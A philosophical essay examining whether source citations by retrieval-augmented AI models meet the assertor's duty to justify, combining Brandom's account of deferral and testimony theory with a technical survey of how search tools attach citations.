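# Source citation by retrieval-augmented models as deferral of the duty to justify

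## How a model comes to cite, and what an asserter owes

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives documents from a search as part of its input when it writes an answer. Many AI search tools and research assistants work this way, and they usually add numbers or links that cite one of the documents for a sentence in the answer. Human writers also cite sources, and when someone objects to a claim, they can point to the source and let the objector take it up there. When a model cites a source for a sentence, does the citation meet the duty to justify that sentence, or only appear to? (Whether a model can have such a duty at all is a separate dispute. The duty may fall on the company that offers the model, or on the person who passes the answer on.) The answer depends partly on what people owe each other when they make claims, and partly on how the citation was produced, which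 can differ even between citations that look the same.

### What an asserter owes

To assert something is to present it as true and so become answerable for it. The view that an asserter commits to the truth of the claim is influential, according to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*.

Suppose Ana tells her neighbour Tom that the pharmacy shuts at six on Saturdays, and Tom asks how she knows. His question is a challenge, a request for the grounds of a claim. (An objection would also count, such as that he bought aspirin there at seven last week.) Ana now has a justificatory burden, which means she should show that she was entitled to make the claim. She can do this herself by telling Tom that she saw the shutters come down last Saturday, or she can say that the pharmacist told her. In the second case she relies on testimony, which is someone's telling that something is so, taken as a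 reason to believe it. If Tom still has doubts, he can take them to the pharmacist. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats this appeal as deferral to another asserter. It works only under certain conditions, most obviously that the pharmacist exists and did say six.

Philosophers disagree about how much Ana has to show. Timothy Williamson holds that people may assert only what they know, partly because "How do you know that?" is such a natural thing to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion calls this the least compelling argument for his rule. A speaker can answer the question by giving good reasons for the claim, without proving that she knows it. "Are you sure?" is just as natural a question, so the same reasoning would forbid people to assert anything they aren't certain of. Good reasons are a low enough standard to be fair to a citing machine, so the argument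 here doesn't depend on the stricter rule.

Tom may also wonder whether the pharmacist's word is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing that your team won last night from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, but less clearly in believing the stranger. Reductionists require the hearer to have independent reasons for trusting the speaker. Their opponents think a hearer may believe what she hears unless there is reason to doubt it. The standard complaint against this view is that it would let people believe a random blogger, and a web search can return such a source.

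### Four sentences about a bridge

To illustrate the possible failures, suppose someone asks a retrieval-augmented model about a closed bridge. The search finds three documents, and the model answers in four sentences.

| | Sentence in the answer | Cited document | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The bridge closed in March 2021. | Document 1, a newspaper report | The closure in March 2021 |
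| s2 | Inspectors found cracks in two beams. | Document 2, the inspection report | One cracked beam |
| s3 | Repairs will cost 14 million dollars. | Document 3, council minutes | The 14 million dollar figure |
| s4 | It carried 9,000 vehicles a day. | None | |

The citations in s1 and s3 support their sentences. Sentence s2 has an unsupported citation, meaning that the source exists but does not support the sentence. The inspectors did record a crack, so a reader who skimmed the report for the word "crack" could easily conclude that the citation was sound. Sentence s4 has a missing citation, which a reader may not notice after three numbered sentences. The example contains no fabricated citation, which is a citation to a source that does not exist. It would have one if the model had attributed the figure of 9,000 vehicles to a county traffic survey that nobody carried out.

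### From the question to the marker

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the task a compact notation. Given a query q and retrieved passages p₁ to pₖ, the system answers with a series of statements s₁, s₂ and so on. Each statement sᵢ has a set Cᵢ, possibly empty, of the numbers of the passages it cites. For the bridge, k is 3, C₁ is {1}, C₂ is {2}, C₃ is {3} and C₄ is empty. The notation specifies only the form of an answer. It does not require passage 2 to support statement 2, so a system can produce a well-formed answer in which every citation is wrong.

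The process starts with a search query, and in current products the model often decides whether to search. OpenAI leaves this choice to the model in its main web search tool, and so does AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Google says its Gemini models examine the prompt, decide whether a search would help, and then write and run one or more queries. In Google's example, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, and the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". In the bridge example, the model might search for the bridge's name with "closure" and again with "inspection".

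Amazon's tool returns a title, a web address and a snippet of text for each result. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search within it. The difference could matter for s2, because a snippet of the inspection report may not include the line that gives the number of beams.

Many retrieval systems turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and rank passages by the cosine of the angle between the query and passage vectors, a·b / (|a||b|). Texts on the same topic get a high score. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the score captures little besides topic. A search for the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y will return papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails or study something else. Similarly, a report that inspectors found no cracks in the beams might rank about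 as high as a report that they found two. Search therefore finds passages that might support a claim, and a later step in the process has to check whether they do.

In the standard set-up, software joins the passages and the question into a single input, called the context. The model then generates the answer from this context one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) stress that plain retrieval-augmented generation does not come with references to its sources, and that developers must add a mechanism for them. LangChain's guide for programmers, *How to get a RAG application to add citations*, lists five such mechanisms.

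### Where the marker comes from

Schreieder and colleagues sort systems mainly by when the evidence arrives. Of the 126 approaches in their survey that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing, 18% after writing, and 4% during it, while in the other 20% the user supplies them. For the duty to justify, it is more useful to sort systems by what produces the citation marker. The model may recall the marker from training or write it inline from the documents in view, a later process may match it to the finished answer, or software may copy it from the retrieved text.

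Recall is the least constrained of these. A model without a search tool can still produce an author, a title and a year, but it generates them as it does any other text, by continuing with likely words, so the title may not belong to any publication. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models with no retrieval component, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly gave broken links and made up titles and authors. Recall permits every kind of error: the source may not exist, it may exist but contain something else, or the model may give no source. A model with a search tool can still cite from recall. It may skip the search if it has that choice, and even with three documents in its context, it can write "according to a 2019 traffic survey" from recall.

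Inline citation ties the marker to a list. Qian and colleagues call it intrinsic attribution, because the model treats citations as ordinary tokens and writes them along with the answer. In OpenAI's citation formatting guide for developers, each document or block of text gets an ID, such as "block5". The model writes the ID inside a special marker, which software finds and turns into a link. OpenAI recommends prompting the model never to invent an ID, so models presumably do invent them. The software can easily catch an invented ID because it has the full list and can discard any ID that is not on it.

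A valid ID on the wrong sentence is much harder to catch. This happens in s2, and also when a model credits one document with a claim from another, an error Wallat and colleagues describe. If the model had tagged the 14 million dollars with document 1, the link would open a real newspaper report that doesn't mention repair costs. The order of writing may not help. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes inline citation as a local choice based on the text so far and the evidence the model has. OpenAI's prompts put the marker after the punctuation, so the sentence about two beams is already complete when the model picks a document to go with it. A reasoning model may well have settled on its source earlier, but the format doesn't require this. The model can also leave the marker out, as in s4.

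Matching separates writing from citing entirely, with a second process that looks for sources after the answer is written. Cohere's *RAG Citations* offers developers a choice between this and inline citation. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then attaches citations to parts of it. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes, with slightly less precision. LangChain does the matching with a second call to a language model, which annotates the finished answer.

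The tool described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* is the most separate from the writing process. It accepts any text, by a human or a machine, along with up to 200 reference passages, and treats each sentence as one claim. A sentence gets a citation only if the passages support all of it. In Google's example, the sentence that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film. Sentence s2 should also get none. That seems right for anyone who relies on the number of beams, though it hides from the reader that the inspectors did find a crack.

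Software that matches from a fixed list of passages can match badly, but it cannot make up a source, though a second language model still might. Qian and colleagues report that measures of word overlap take little computation but need a threshold that is difficult to set, while classifiers that test whether a passage entails a sentence are more accurate but have trouble when a sentence needs two passages together. Even a good match doesn't show how the sentence was produced. Suppose the model remembered the March 2021 closure from its training data and wrote s1 before any search took place. The matcher would still find the newspaper report and attach it, and the reader would see exactly the answer in the table. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, and they use the term "post-rationalization" for attaching a source to a sentence that was not based on it. *C²-Cite*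 (2026) describes a family of methods that try to trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, but these methods require extra computation.

With copying, software does as much of the citing as it can. Anthropic's *Citations* describes the fullest version among the main providers. A developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences. The model writes its answer with short pointers to those sentences, and software replaces each pointer with the exact passage and its position in the document. Because the model never writes out the quoted passage, the developer does not pay for it as output. Anthropic also states that the feature will only cite documents, and places in them, that the developer supplied. This rules out fabricated sources and misquotation in the cited passage, but the model can still misquote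 the source in its own sentence.

The web search tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI copy less. They attach a web address to the answer and mark which part of the answer it belongs to. Google's sample program prints the model's own sentence about the football final under the label "Cited text", whereas Anthropic's "cited_text" field holds the words of the source. A reader of s2 who gets the source's words sees "one cracked beam" beside "two beams" and can catch the error quickly, while a reader who gets only an address has to go through the inspection report to find it.

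The model still chooses the passage, so copying is inline citation with the clerical work automated, and it doesn't prevent poor choices or omissions. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee one, and it warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may return few citations or none. OpenAI lets developers see every address the model consulted during a search, which is often a longer list than the citations. The figure of 9,000 vehicles in s4 could have come from one of those uncited pages, from training data, or from no source at all, and someone who challenges it has only the answer itself to consult.

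## How a human speaker defers to an authority

When Ana tells Tom that the pharmacist gave her the closing time, she refers his doubts to the pharmacist. It isn't obvious why this counts as answering him, since Ana may know nothing about how the pharmacy sets its hours. Brandom's *Asserting* (2019, first published in 1983) explains it by what speakers permit each other to do.

### A licence and a duty

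Brandom starts from the claim that someone who asserts a sentence offers it to others as a premise. Once a pharmacist has said that the shop shuts at six on Saturdays, her hearers may repeat it and draw conclusions from it, such as that there is no point in going at half past six. He compares this licence to a theatre ticket, which entitles the buyer to a seat that it would otherwise be wrong to take. But if nobody needs permission to assert things, the pharmacist's licence is worthless, because her hearers could have said the same without it, and if people do need permission, she must have got hers from somewhere.

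Brandom's solution is to place a justificatory burden on the speaker. The pharmacist's licence holds only if she can show, when challenged, that she is entitled to her claim. Until someone challenges her, everyone may treat the claim as in order. She answers a challenge with further assertions (say, that she is the one who locks up), which the challenger may also question. Brandom doesn't set a point in advance where the questions have to stop.

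Ana takes on the same burden when she repeats the claim to Tom. But because she has relied on the pharmacist's licence, she can meet it by deferring to the pharmacist, who should then receive any further challenges. Brandom developed this account in the third chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994). There he describes an asserter's authority as including "an offer to pick up the justificatory check" for people who repeat the claim, a line Wanderer quotes in *Brandom's Challenges*.

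Tom can accept the deferral and still disagree. Brandom imagines someone who says that there is a candle in front of her, when her hearer believes that she is facing a mirror. The hearer can grant that she is justified, given what she can see, without believing that a candle is there. Similarly, Tom can grant that Ana was entitled to rely on the pharmacist and still set out at half past six, because he remembers buying aspirin at seven last week. Successful deferral shows that Ana was entitled to make her claim, but the claim may still be false.

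### Reasons, authorities and observation

Ana could also answer that the pharmacy keeps the hours of the shopping centre it stands in, and that the centre shuts at six. Brandom calls this content-based authority, because she supports her claim with another claim from which it follows. He calls deferral person-based authority. Wanderer mentions a third way to answer in a note, which depends on a speaker's reliability. Ana does something like this when she says that she saw the shutters come down. In *Asserting*, Brandom treats a report about the speaker's surroundings as in order unless the challenger has some special reason to doubt it, such as bad light or a hidden mirror.

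If Ana and Tom happen to be standing outside the shop at five past six, she can simply point. In a footnote, Brandom suggests that "Look for yourself" is a deferral too, with the world in the place of the pharmacist. It is as if the world had asserted that the shutters are down. Nobody can ask the world for its reasons, so the questioning ends there. He calls this way of seeing reports idiosyncratic and notes that nothing else in his account depends on it. Still, it picks out a real difference among sources. A writer who cites a photograph of a cracked beam invites the reader to look, whereas one who cites a newspaper report asks the reader to take a journalist's word. (Even with the photograph, the reader has to take somebody's word for which bridge it is.)

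A speaker may also have authority that exempts them from giving grounds. Brandom's example is the Pope speaking ex cathedra, whom the faithful may rely on but may not ask for justification. A higher court's ruling has a somewhat similar force for a lower court. Brandom regards such "bare assertions" as parasitic on ordinary assertions. They are useful only because people who do owe each other justifications can appeal to them.

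Using someone as evidence is easily mistaken for deferring to them. Ana's uncle grumbles about rain on some mornings, and she has noticed that it nearly always rains on those days. She tells Tom to take an umbrella, and when he asks why, she says, "My uncle says it'll rain." If she means that her uncle has a good record, she is using him as evidence. Wanderer points out that a person used in this way may not know that he is reliable, and may not even endorse the claim, so the responsibility for justifying it does not move to him. Ana has made an inference and has to defend both its premises: that he said it, and that he is usually right. She could make the same kind of inference from a barometer, without deferring to it. If she is deferring to her uncle, on Brandom's account, she needs no record of his successes, but he must have made the claim and be able to answer for it.

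### When the authority fails

Suppose Tom asks the pharmacist why she thinks the shop shuts at six, and she cannot say because she guessed. According to Brandom, her assertion then no longer licenses others to make the claim. Ana can no longer defer to her, and neither can anyone else who repeated the claim or drew conclusions from it, including any neighbours Ana told. The shop may well shut at six, and Ana may have other grounds for saying so, but she now has to give them.

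In *Making It Explicit*, a speaker can lose entitlement to a claim sooner, because a serious objection is enough to suspend it. Brandom describes an onlooker who keeps score of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. When the onlooker regards a challenge as successful, he stops treating the asserter as entitled to her claim until she has vindicated it, and in the meantime nobody can inherit entitlement from her.

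The pharmacist can't avoid a challenge by staying silent. Wanderer argues that silence has to count the same as a poor defence, because someone who recognizes a challenge and doesn't respond has rejected it. Wanderer exempts a bare request for reasons, which implies no doubt and which a speaker may ignore, but adds that people who ask for reasons in everyday life usually do have doubts.

Brandom holds that a justification is whatever the community treats as one, or whatever its members "will let assertors get away with". Taken crudely, this would let Ana defer to a pharmacist she had made up, as long as Tom never went to the shop. Brandom can answer this worry because he ties the significance of a remark to how the community does or *would* respond to it. Neighbours who found out that there was no pharmacist would stop accepting the deferral, and that seems enough to make it a bad one from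 the start. But until somebody checks, the community treats a bad deferral exactly as it treats a good one.

### Passing the buck

Philosophers of testimony call a similar idea epistemic buck-passing. They focus mostly on what a hearer gains by believing a speaker, and less on what the speaker owes. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* summarizes Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler as holding that when someone challenges a belief, the believer may pass the challenge on only if she got the belief from testimony. If Ana had worked out the closing time from the shopping centre's hours, she would have nobody to refer Tom to.

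In this summary, the right to pass the buck diminishes the believer's responsibility, whereas Brandom writes that the deferrer's responsibility is discharged. "Diminishes" seems closer to how people treat each other. If Tom walks two miles to a closed shop, he will be cross with the pharmacist and probably a little cross with Ana.

Part of the disagreement is about which questions Ana can pass on. She can refer Tom to the pharmacist if he asks why the shop shuts at six, but if he asks why she trusts the pharmacist, reductionists, who demand independent reasons, will want her to answer. Goldberg argues that reductionists can nonetheless accept buck-passing, and with it the idea that testimony gives people a unique kind of knowledge. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, distinguish a weaker from a stronger notion of buck-passing and use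 the stronger one to defend anti-reductionism against Goldberg. The dispute is unsettled, so someone who cites a source would do well to assume she will have to explain her trust in it herself.

Passing the duty to justify a claim to an authority also works only if the authority can't deny having made the claim. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* describes a driver who is running out of fuel and asks a stranger where to get some. The stranger says that there is a gas station around the corner, and the driver takes her to mean that it is open. If it turns out to be shut, she can say that she only meant it as a place to try. Speakers can also deny what they seem to have said outright. Someone planning a car trip says that Matt has three kids, knowing that he has five, and when Matt's family doesn't fit in the car, the speaker claims to have meant *at least* three. An asserter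 ordinarily has to defend a claim or retract it, but these speakers can instead say that the hearer misunderstood them.

This matters to anyone who repeats what a source suggested as if the source had stated it. If the driver tells a friend that the gas station is open, and the friend later complains, it won't help to send the friend to the stranger, who can fairly reply that she only suggested it was open.

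### Assurance and the eavesdropper

According to the assurance view, held by Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and others, the pharmacist's word shifts responsibility because a speaker who tells someone something guarantees it to that person, and so takes responsibility for the hearer's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hinchman's definition of telling, in which the hearer has to recognize a set of intentions. In this case, the pharmacist intends Ana to get a reason to believe that the shop shuts at six, to recognize this intention, and to get the reason directly by recognizing it.

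Defenders of the view do not regard this reason as evidence. A fingerprint on a shop counter is evidence that you were there, whether or not you meant to leave it. But an assurance supports a claim only because the speaker intended it to.

Jennifer Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing. She judges what people say as well as you do, knows the same things about your friend, and, like you, has no reason for doubt. Your friend has given an assurance to you but not to Evelyn, yet her belief seems just as good as yours, so it is unclear what the assurance added. Critics also object that Hinchman's definition requires a great deal of thinking about other people's thoughts. Young children may not be capable of this, yet they learn plenty from what people tell them.

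McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, replies that the assurance does make a difference, though not the one Lackey was looking for. The person a speaker addresses may pass the buck back to the speaker, but an eavesdropper may not. Evelyn can therefore have just as much evidence as you that the shop is open, but she can't tell a challenger to take it up with your friend.

Wanderer explains that Brandom's account allows anyone who comes across an assertion to defer to its author, because the right to do so comes from the rules of the practice and not from anything like a promise. Wanderer thinks the assurance view's trouble comes from its comparison with promising. A friend who promises to buy lunch can make sure she does, but if she tells you that Arsenal have been playing abysmally, she has no control over how they have been playing, so it is hard to see how her commitment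 to you could be a reason to believe it. Jonathan Adler similarly argues that the moral bond between speaker and hearer does not make the claim more likely to be true.

Most readers of documents are closer to Evelyn than to Ana. If an engineer writes an inspection report for a council, a resident who later cites it isn't its addressee. If McMyler's rule applies here, the resident can use the report as evidence but can't make the engineer answerable for what she repeats. That seems too strict for published writing. People hold a public report's author to its contents no matter who quotes them, and a published work arguably addresses anyone who reads it. The rule is more convincing for a private diary, whose author never agreed to answer to anyone.

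Even on Brandom's account, an asserter licenses only some people to rely on what is said. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead licenses the other characters to draw conclusions from it, but not the theatre audience. A writer who cites a line from a novel or a satirical article as fact makes the same mistake as a theatregoer who goes home and tells their family that the king is dead.

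### What stays with the person who defers

When Ana tells Tom that the pharmacist said six, she makes an assertion of her own, and she is responsible for defending it. If the pharmacist said half past six, Ana can't defend her claim by replying that pharmacists know their own hours.

A speaker who defers to an authority also answers for anything she adds. Brandom lets people who rely on an assertion defer challenges to its immediate consequences as well, but Wanderer describes a limit. If one person asserts p, and a second person thinks that q follows from p while the first does not, the second cannot send challenges to q back to the first. Suppose Ana tells Tom that he can't collect his prescription after six. This follows from what the pharmacist told her only if the pharmacy has no late collection window. The pharmacist said nothing about that, and may even know that there is one. Ana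 must therefore answer Tom's complaint about his prescription.

She also remains responsible for her choice of source. According to Brandom, she may rely on any unchallenged assertion, even if she knows nothing about the record of the person who made it. But Wanderer notes that she may do so only if she has no other commitments that are incompatible with the claim. If Ana herself bought the aspirin at seven last week, she can't cite the pharmacist without mentioning that.

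One of Lackey's cases suggests that a hearer needs to be more alert than that. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin tells him, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Kevin could hardly be a better source on this, yet the critics deny that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed Kevin even given massive evidence that Kevin was lying. By the same reasoning, Ana must have been ready to reject a bad source, even though the one she found was good.

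If the pharmacist later admits that she gave the weekday time by mistake, Ana has to find other grounds for her claim or take it back. It is less clear exactly when this duty begins, but presumably it begins when Ana learns of the mistake or could easily have learned of it, since nobody could keep checking the sources for everything they have ever repeated.

Brandom also separates the duty to justify a claim from two other responsibilities. People are answerable for assertions as they are for any conduct, for example when a remark is rude or impolitic, and they may be liable to punishment. Deferral covers only the duty to justify. Suppose Ana had promised a sick neighbour that she would go and check the hours, but had asked the pharmacist's cousin instead. She could name the cousin as her source, but the neighbour could still reasonably be annoyed that she hadn't gone.

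### Five conditions of deferral

The following five conditions for a successful deferral are a reconstruction from Brandom and the writers on testimony, none of whom gives a full list.

| Condition | What it requires | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source exists | There is a pharmacist |
| Support | The source says what the speaker cites it for | She said that the shop shuts at six on Saturdays |
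| Standing | The source is itself entitled to the claim | She can justify it if Tom asks |
| Inheritance | The speaker got the claim from the source | Ana says it because the pharmacist told her |
| Access | The challenger can reach the source | Tom can find her at the counter |

Existence and access are needed because Tom must have a source to which he can take further challenges. Support matters because the pharmacist offers to answer only for her own claim, and standing matters because her licence fails if she cannot defend that claim. Inheritance is the least secure of the five conditions, because Tom might get a good answer from a source that Ana never used. Still, Brandom describes the deferrer as having exercised a right to rely on the author, and Goldberg and McMyler give the right to pass the buck only to people whose beliefs came from testimony. If a model can defer at all, the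 sentence about two cracked beams in the bridge example fails on support, because the inspectors recorded only one. A citation to a traffic survey that nobody carried out would fail on existence, and so could not meet the other conditions either.

A source can have standing without believing the claim, so standing is harder to define than the table suggests. Lackey imagines Stella, a creationist who teaches biology. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe. Lackey argues that the pupils can learn something from Stella that she doesn't know herself. The case also applies to deferral. A parent who doubts what a pupil says can go to Stella, and she can point to the textbooks even though she doesn't believe the claim.

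In a contrasting case from Lackey, an eye doctor tells Persia that the drops he has given her will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time her eyes are fine. She ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot, and tells her friend Fred. Lackey argues that Fred, who has heard nothing about the drops, now knows that there was a badger. But suppose someone doubts Fred's story and asks Persia about the drops. She has no good answer, because she had no reason to disregard her doctor, so Fred can no longer defer to her. If Lackey is right, Fred knew about the badger all along, which means that a person can know something from a source without being able to defer to that source. Standing concerns the ability to defer.

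The inheritance condition is a much weaker claim than what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the Inheritance View. Defenders of that view hold that a hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence. If your friend tells you that the taco truck is busy, your belief rests on her view of the line. One objection involves two detectives investigating the theft of a curry. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph alone took it, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, but if you had inherited all their evidence, your evidence would conflict with itself.

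The example of the detectives also shows that a speaker may be worse off naming two sources than one. If you defer to Dell alone, a challenger will hear a convincing case against Steph, but if you name both detectives, the challenger will find that each detective's case is an objection to the other's.

### An expert, a rumour and a dead author

Suppose Ana tells Tom to put heat on his sprained ankle and says that her physiotherapist recommends it. In fact, Ana has misremembered, and the physiotherapist told her to use ice. The physiotherapist exists, is qualified to advise on ankles, and can be reached by phone. She is also, in a sense, where Ana got the idea. The deferral fails only because she doesn't support the advice. Her qualifications make matters worse, since they are the reason Tom might not call her to check.

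Ana might instead have misremembered who gave her the advice. Suppose her football coach told her to use ice, but she names the physiotherapist, who happens to give all her patients the same advice. If Tom calls the physiotherapist, she will give him a full defence of the claim. Every condition holds except inheritance. The mistake does not harm Tom's ankle, but Ana has told him something false about how she came to her view.

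Each step in a rumour can look sound. Ana says that the village school is closing. She heard it from Tom, who heard it from the hairdresser, who heard it from a customer. Tom exists, he did say it, Ana did get it from him, and anyone can ask him about it. The problem is his standing, which depends on the hairdresser's, which depends on the customer's. Brandom sets no limit on the length of such a chain, and a long one is harmless if it ends with someone who can justify the claim, such as the head teacher. But the customer may have heard it from Ana's husband, who heard it from Ana. Everyone in the circle can then defer to someone else, and nobody has any grounds to give. If Ana says only that "people are saying" the school will close, she hasn't even named anyone for a challenger to ask.

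Dead authors are the most awkward of these cases because so much of what people cite is by them. A local historian writes that the mill burned down in 1874 and cites a memoir by the miller's daughter, who died in 1931. Tom can read the memoir, but he can't question her. Wanderer's reason for treating silence as a failed defence doesn't apply to her, because silence amounts to rejection only when it comes from someone who has recognized the challenge, and she has not. If silence always counted as a failed defence, every dead author would lose her authority the first time someone raised a doubt, and historians would have hardly any sources left.

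The memoir's author can defend her claim only with the grounds she wrote down. If she recorded that she watched the fire from the river bank, that tells a reader how she knew, but it doesn't answer the objection of a reader who has found an insurance claim for the mill dated 1876. The historian would have to answer that objection with reasons, because deferring to the memoir would no longer help. Access to an author therefore comes in degrees, since a living author can respond to new objections, while a text contains answers only to those its author foresaw. Had the memoir been in a private collection that only the historian had seen, Tom could not even have checked that it mentions a fire, and would have had only the historian's word.

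## What a sentence with a citation claims

When Ana mentions the pharmacist, Tom can usually tell from the conversation what she is using the pharmacist for. A reader who finds "[1]" at the end of a sentence has much less to go on. Take the first sentence of the bridge answer, "The bridge closed in March 2021 [1]", where document 1 is a newspaper article. The writer may be claiming that the bridge closed in March and offering the article as evidence. The writer may be making the same claim but leaving its defence to the journalist. Or the writer may only be passing on what the journalist wrote, without taking a view on when the bridge closed. (If a model produced the sentence, "the writer" stands for whoever answers for it.)

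### Evidence, deferral and mere reporting

| | Offering evidence | Deferring | Only reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's commitment | The bridge closed in March, and the article is good evidence of it | The bridge closed in March, and the journalist can answer for that | The journalist wrote that the bridge closed in March |
| A challenge the writer must answer | "Is that newspaper usually right about dates?" | "Did the journalist really write that?" | "Did the journalist really write that?" |
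| If the bridge closed in April | Withdraw the date | Withdraw the date | Nothing to withdraw |
| If the article gives no date | Withdraw the citation, and find other evidence or drop the date | Withdraw the citation, and defend the date or drop it | Withdraw the whole sentence |

Someone who only reports what a source says has made no error if the source is wrong. A historian who writes that, according to Ptolemy, the sun goes round the earth has nothing to retract. But if Ptolemy had never held that view, the historian's sentence would be false. A writer who offered the newspaper article as evidence, and was wrong about what it said, might still be able to support the claim with a dated photograph of the barriers.

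A writer who defers to the journalist can answer "How do you know?" by referring the reader to the journalist. A writer who only reports what the journalist said doesn't need to, because that writer hasn't claimed anything about the bridge.

### What the wording settles

A test from the philosophy of language helps to distinguish "The bridge closed in March 2021 [1]" from "According to [1], the bridge closed in March 2021". In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) study hedges, expressions such as "I think", "perhaps" and "reportedly" that weaken a speaker's commitment. They point out that a speaker can hedge a claim and then admit to not knowing whether it is true. "Jane reportedly left the party, but I don't know whether she did" is fine, but without "reportedly" the sentence sounds absurd.

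The same is true of the sentence about the bridge. It makes sense to write "According to the newspaper, the bridge closed in March 2021, but I don't know whether it did", but not "The bridge closed in March 2021 [1], but I don't know whether it did". This suggests that a sentence with a bare citation number is an ordinary assertion, and that the number isn't a hedge.

"According to" is harder to classify because its effect depends on the question. Benton and van Elswyk show this with "Jane probably left the party", which is a full-strength claim about probability if someone has asked who *probably* left, but a weakened claim about Jane if someone has asked who left. Similarly, if a user asks what the newspaper says about the bridge, "According to the newspaper, it closed in March" only reports what the newspaper says. If the user asks when the bridge closed, the same sentence gives March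 as the answer. People mostly ask search tools about the world rather than documents, so they will often take an attributed sentence as a cautious claim about the world.

Word order also affects what the writer claims. The linguist Koev contrasts "Jill said that the dean flirted with the secretary" with "The dean, Jill said, flirted with the secretary". In the second, the speaker asserts that the dean flirted, and the hearer also understands this as Jill's claim. The parenthetical "Jill said" adjusts how strongly the speaker asserts it. So "The bridge, the newspaper reported, closed in March" commits the writer to the date in a way that "The newspaper reported that the bridge closed in March" need not.

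A direct quotation also commits the writer to the exact words. If the answer reads, "The bridge 'closed to all traffic' in March [1]", but the journalist wrote "shut to all vehicles", the writer has to withdraw the quotation even though the bridge did close. A reader could also fairly object that the writer took the words out of context, for example if the journalist was describing a rumour. Quotation marks don't show whether the writer agrees with the words, since people quote things to endorse, report or mock them.

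Philosophers disagree about whether a hedged assertion is an assertion at all. Benton and van Elswyk explain that if the rule is to assert only what you know, hedged statements must be another kind of act, because people properly make them without knowing. More permissive theories count them as assertions held to a lower standard. For the duty to justify, this classification matters less than the fact that hedging reduces what the speaker has to defend. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that theories based on commitment, such as Brandom's, can explain this reduction. They argue that if asserting a claim is just undertaking to defend it, admitting you are unsure shouldn't change what you have undertaken. A defender could reply that the speaker undertakes to defend a weaker claim. This reply works quite well for "according to", where it is easy to state the weaker claim that the journalist wrote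 it.

### How much an attribution takes off the speaker

Ordinary listeners blame speakers less for a false claim if the speakers mention a source. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, gave 427 people short stories in which two speakers made conflicting statements about the same event. In one story, you ask your two brothers about a basketball game you missed. One says the Lakers beat the Celtics 105 to 92, and the other says the Lakers won by two points. Each brother either just states his claim or begins it with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that". Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they believed each speaker. They then learned that both speakers were wrong (the Celtics had won) and rated how much they blamed each one for misleading them.

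When one speaker said "Somebody told me" and the other made a bare assertion, people believed the first speaker 1.73 points less on average and blamed them 1.54 points less. Saying "I saw that" instead of making a bare assertion made little difference, probably because people often took bare assertions as first-hand reports.

Unlike "somebody told me", a citation names its source. Mahr and Csibra note that a specific second-hand source can be better than first-hand experience, as when your doctor knows more than you do about the cause of your symptoms. A citation may therefore make a sentence more believable while still reducing the blame on its writer, though this experiment didn't test that. Mahr and Csibra also describe work in which people who passed on rumours tended to credit "a friend of a friend", which kept the rumour believable and the speaker hard to blame. But in another study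 they cite, speakers who hedged with "I suspect that" still lost reputation when they were wrong.

In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedges survive because hearers learn from them how risky it is to rely on a claim. If hedges only protected speakers, hearers would have no reason to accept them. He adds that speakers can exploit this by hedging claims they actually know, and that they are hard to catch because they can always say they had doubts. The hearer then has grounds for only a weaker belief. For example, an answer that puts "sources suggest" in front of a closing date printed in the council's own notice protects the writer, but leaves a reader who needs the date less sure of it than the notice would have made them.

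### "I was only reporting"

A speaker can also try to weaken a claim after making it, like the car-trip planner who claimed to have meant *at least* three kids. Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, holds that speakers take full responsibility for the truth of a message only when they state it explicitly, and that if they only imply it, nobody can refute what they later say about their private intentions. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* calls this kind of denial the "mismatch move" and argues that explicit statements sometimes allow it too.

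With citations, a writer makes the mismatch move by answering a challenge with "I was only reporting what the source says." Whether this harms the reader depends on whether the source supports the claim. Suppose Tom reads that inspectors found cracks in two beams [2] and repeats it at a council meeting, where someone objects. If the inspectors recorded two cracked beams, Tom can refer the objector to them, and it hardly matters what the writer claims to have been doing. But if they recorded only one, they won't defend the claim that there were two. If the writer then says that "[2]" only marked where to read about the cracks, Tom has nobody left to pass the challenge to.

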